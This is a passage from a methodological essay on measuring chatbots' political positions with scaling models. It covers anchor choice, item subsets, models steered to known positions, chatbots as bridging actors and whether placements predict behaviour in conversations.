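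Zheng compared the two groups in four surveys from 2008 and 2016. The questions' loadings, which correspond to discriminations, did not differ significantly in any survey, but the thresholds, which correspond to cutpoints, differed in all four. In most of the surveys, Black respondents chose the authoritarian answer at a lower level of the underlying trait, but in one the pattern was reversed for three of the four questions. Zheng concludes that correcting for the threshold differences changes the racial gap but does not eliminate it.

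The anchors are a reason for caution. Zheng used four per survey, on subjects such as enjoying complex problems, being able to relax, and feelings towards Latino, Asian and Jewish people and the alt-right. The anchors' thresholds differed between the groups in three of the four surveys. Zheng argues that anchors need only equal loadings, but elsewhere accepts that at least one item must also have equal thresholds to separate a real gap from a shift in the questions. The second position is correct, because equal loadings fix the scale's unit but not its zero point.

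Some anchors are also almost unrelated to authoritarianism. In one survey, their loadings for white respondents are between 0.035 and 0.056 in absolute value. With a loading of 0.05, a gap of one standard deviation in authoritarianism would change the tendency to agree with an anchor by only 0.05 standard deviations. A trivial difference in how the groups read the anchor could therefore be mistaken for a large gap in authoritarianism.

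It is also unclear which items Zheng held equal across groups. The main text describes holding the anchors equal and letting the child-rearing questions differ, while the appendix describes the reverse. In the published estimates for one 2016 survey, three of the four child-rearing questions have identical thresholds in both groups, which matches the appendix. If the appendix is right, the correction for that survey assumed that the suspect questions were comparable. Zheng's simulations recover a known gap of 0.2, but their anchors are free of DIF by construction.

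For chatbots, the researcher should choose anchors clearly related to the political dimension, justify each one before looking at the answers, and report positions under several sets of anchors. If a model is left of the median voter under one defensible set and right of it under another, its placement does not hold.

To run a DIF test, researchers must also specify the groups in advance, and chatbots may not form a single group. Yuki Shiraito, James Lo and Santiago Olivella developed a Bayesian method that finds the groups while it estimates the positions. It gives each group its own item parameters and infers the number of groups from the data. They applied it to a survey that asked voters about real roll calls, and found that researchers could safely compare some of the voters with legislators, but not a sizeable share of them.

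If a chatbot falls into a group that contains no legislators, its distance from any legislator has no clear meaning. Falling into a group with legislators is weaker evidence that the distance is meaningful, because chatbots whose cutpoints all shift by the same amount would still join that group.

### Different subsets of items

A placement should not depend on a few items, so the researcher can re-estimate it from parts of the questionnaire. Dropping one topic at a time is popular but insensitive. If a topic supplies a share s of the information, dropping it moves the estimate by about

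s/(1 − s) × (overall position − position on that topic)

If all questions are equally informative, a topic with four of the 46 questions supplies about 9 per cent of the information. Dropping those four would move a chatbot's overall position by only 0.1, even if its position on that topic were a full unit away, so the placement would look stable. Estimating a position from each topic alone shows the difference.

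Chance differences between subsets can be large. If 46 questions give a standard error of 0.3, each half gives 0.42, and the difference between halves has a standard error of 0.6. A single chatbot can therefore move by a whole unit between random halves by chance, but it is harder to attribute the shift to chance if forty chatbots all move in the same direction.

Such a pattern is easiest to interpret if the researcher has a reason for dividing the items that way. One useful split separates items where yes is the liberal answer from items where yes is the conservative answer. If a habit of agreeing adds c to the exponent of every yes, the chatbot's estimated position is c/a too far left on the first set and c/a too far right on the second, where a is the size of the discrimination. With c = 0.5 and a = 2, the two positions are half a unit apart. For bills, the researcher can separate famous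 from obscure ones. For court cases, the obvious comparison is between all cases and those in which the judges disagreed.

### Models with known positions

Passing all these checks still doesn't show that the scale can recognise a conservative chatbot. To find out, the researcher can create one.

In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025), Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos steered three small models towards five positions, from progressive left to conservative right. They used a prompt that named the position, further training on politicians' statements and other political texts, or both. They then asked every version whether it would co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills in Congress, and scored the answers together with members' real co-sponsorships on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right).

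| Model and method | Progressive left | Left | Centre | Right | Conservative right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, prompt only | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B, prompt only | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompt only | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Phi-2, training only | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B, training only | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
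| Llama 3 8B, training only | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

The order is correct in every row, and also in the three rows for models with both training and a prompt. The distances are less reliable. Progressive members of Congress average 0.11, but the models trained to be progressive score 0.23 to 0.26, close to the 0.25 average for members who are merely left-wing. The progressive and left versions of Llama 3 are almost indistinguishable after training. A researcher who used this scale on unknown chatbots could trust only large gaps between them.

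Paschalides and colleagues count a score as a match if it is within one standard deviation of the members' average for that position, and conclude that training works better than prompting. They mark 33 of the 45 scores in their table as matches, but only 23 meet the rule, including 7 of 15 each for prompting alone and training alone. The averages in their appendix would also give different results from the table, so the raw scores are the better guide.

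This test is also limited because the prompts included the party of each bill's sponsor. A model could produce the correct order without understanding any of the bills, by backing more Republican-sponsored bills the further right its assigned position was. A cleaner version would leave the sponsor out.

This kind of control would help with the Supreme Court map, where no model reached the conservative end. If a model trained on the opinions of conservative justices also ended up near the centre, the scale could not detect a conservative chatbot, and the map would be little evidence that the tested models aren't conservative.

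### Testing chatbots as bridging actors

Aldahoul and colleagues gave bills, court cases and survey questions to largely the same models. These models could therefore serve as bridging actors, which link the three sets of items on one scale, if each model held the same political position across all three. Political scientists have developed a way to test this assumption for legislators.

*Assessing differences in legislators' revealed preferences* (Lofland, Rodríguez and Moser, 2016) studied the Senate of 2001–2002. Senator James Jeffords left the Republican Party in May 2001, giving the Democrats control. The Senate held 166 votes before his announcement and 467 after it. An earlier analysis by Clinton and colleagues had scaled the two periods separately and compared the results.

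Lofland and colleagues object that separate scales aren't comparable even if the researcher gives each a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Comparing ranks doesn't help, since a senator whose position never changes can drop in rank when a colleague moves past them.

One model gives each senator a position θ₀ in the first period and θ₁ in the second. It starts with some probability that θ₀ = θ₁ and some that the two positions are unrelated, then updates these probabilities using the votes. At the same time, it uses the senators who appear not to have moved to put both periods on the same scale. If the scale is one-dimensional, at least two such senators are needed to determine how far one period's scale is shifted and stretched relative to the other's.

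Lofland and colleagues found at least weak evidence of a change for 14 senators. For seven of them, including Jeffords, John McCain and the Democratic leader Tom Daschle, the probability of a change was above 0.99. They found no such evidence for three senators whom the earlier analysis had singled out. In ten simulated Senates where nobody moved, the method produced almost no false positives at probability thresholds above one half. Borderline results were less reliable, since the evidence of a change for the Republican leader, Trent Lott, disappeared when the researchers replaced the normal curve with the logistic one.

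Lipman, Moser and Rodriguez (2023), in *Explaining Differences in Voting Patterns Across Voting Domains Using Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, added a regression to explain which legislators hold the same position across two kinds of vote. They compared procedural votes with votes on final passage in 21 Houses between 1973 and 2014. Members of the majority party were usually more likely to hold the same position on both, and members from swing districts were usually less likely. Lipman and colleagues attribute this to pressure from parties and constituents. For chatbots, the regression could instead include the model's size, developer and refusal rate.

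The method transfers to chatbots with one serious restriction: it can detect a chatbot that moves differently from the rest, but not a move they all share. Many senators voted in both periods, but no member of Congress in the data also sat on the Court, so only the chatbots connect bills with cases. If every chatbot is half a unit more liberal as a justice than as a legislator, the program will classify them all as unmoved and place the real justices half a unit too far right relative to the legislators.

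### Two models that changed ends

A simple comparison shows that some chatbots fail as bridges. GLM 5 Turbo moves from the conservative end on the bills to the liberal end on the survey, and Phi 3.5 MoE does the opposite. Shifting or stretching a scale never changes the order of the actors on it, so at least one of these two models must have changed position.

One explanation is that a model may express different politics as a legislator than as a voter. Aldahoul and colleagues changed the role and the items together, so separating their effects requires also giving the model the survey questions as a legislator and the bills as a voter. If the order of the models changes with the role, whichever items are used, then the role is responsible.

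If a model's placement changes with the items used, the content of those items may be the reason. Bills cover many subjects that the survey leaves out, and a model can be conservative on those subjects but liberal on healthcare and spending. Comparing placements based only on bills and survey questions about the same subject, such as immigration, would test this.

Noise could also explain why two models switch order between the bills and the survey, especially if readers noticed the pair because it switched. Suppose the models' true order is the same in both exercises, and that repeating each exercise with new items would give positions that correlate with the original ones at r₁ for bills and r₂ for the survey. The correlation between the two exercises would then be about √(r₁r₂), or 0.73 if r₁ is 0.9 and r₂ is 0.6. A much lower correlation across all the models would be evidence that noise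 is not the whole explanation.

GLM 5 Turbo's survey position is more likely to be the error, because its issue scores are implausible and it seldom took a side when the prompts were reworded. Pure noise is also unlikely to have put the model at the conservative end on both bills and cases, although a habit that affects both, such as preferring the side named first, could have. The published results don't show which explanation is right for Phi 3.5 MoE.

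### Predicting what chatbots do elsewhere

A position is more useful if it predicts behaviour outside the questionnaire. Aldahoul and colleagues took 1,019 political conversations between real users and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and put each user's first substantive political question to five newer models. Three other language models then labelled each reply liberal, conservative or neutral, by majority vote. All three produced valid labels for 883 conversations.

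| Source of the replies | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Liberal minus conservative (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | 6.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% | 18.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% | 23.5 |

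The direction agrees with the survey, where every model was on the Democratic side. The order agrees less well. Grok is the least liberal of the five models here, and Grok models were on average the most conservative in the survey, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 is in the middle here and was near the conservative end of the survey. Five models are too few to show whether the two orders are correlated. Aldahoul and colleagues describe the match as one of direction, not of individual issues.

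The judging is also shaky, with an average κ of only 0.38 between pairs of judges. Aldahoul and colleagues say the judges come from laboratories that made none of the five tested models, but Anthropic and Mistral each supplied both a judge and a tested model. The third judge, GPT-4o, comes from the developer whose model wrote the original replies. The judges also classed 59.4 per cent of Grok's replies to requests for alternative histories about the Nazis as conservative, a label that may have little to do with Grok's positions on policy. Human coders who don't know which model wrote a reply would provide a firmer test.

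The persuasion experiment was a harder test of the placements. For each of four topics, Aldahoul and colleagues picked the models with the most conservative and most liberal measured positions, and 1,523 Americans discussed policy proposals with them for three minutes at a time. Models that weren't instructed to argue a side had no detectable effect on participants' views. The estimated effect was −0.2 percentage points, and the confidence interval excluded the smallest effect the researchers had preregistered as meaningful. Instructing models to argue a side raised the effect by 10.6 points.

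A model can lean left without persuading anyone, so this result doesn't refute the placements. A bigger problem for them is that, without instructions, only 50 per cent of conversations ended on the side that the model's measured position implied, compared with 60 per cent with instructions. If a conversation could end on only two sides, 50 per cent is no better than chance, and the measured position did not predict how the model talked about the same topic.

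### What to publish

Readers can repeat most of these tests if a study publishes:

- every answer from every run, including refusals, with the exact prompts, settings, model versions and dates;
- the items' parameters estimated from people alone, and each model's position under both that fit and the joint fit;
- a person-fit statistic for each model, beside those of people at similar positions;
- the anchor items, the reason for choosing each one, and the positions under at least one other set;
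- positions by topic, and separately for items with a liberal yes and a conservative yes;
- the positions of a few models steered to known places on the scale;
- standard errors, with a statement of which sources of variation they include.
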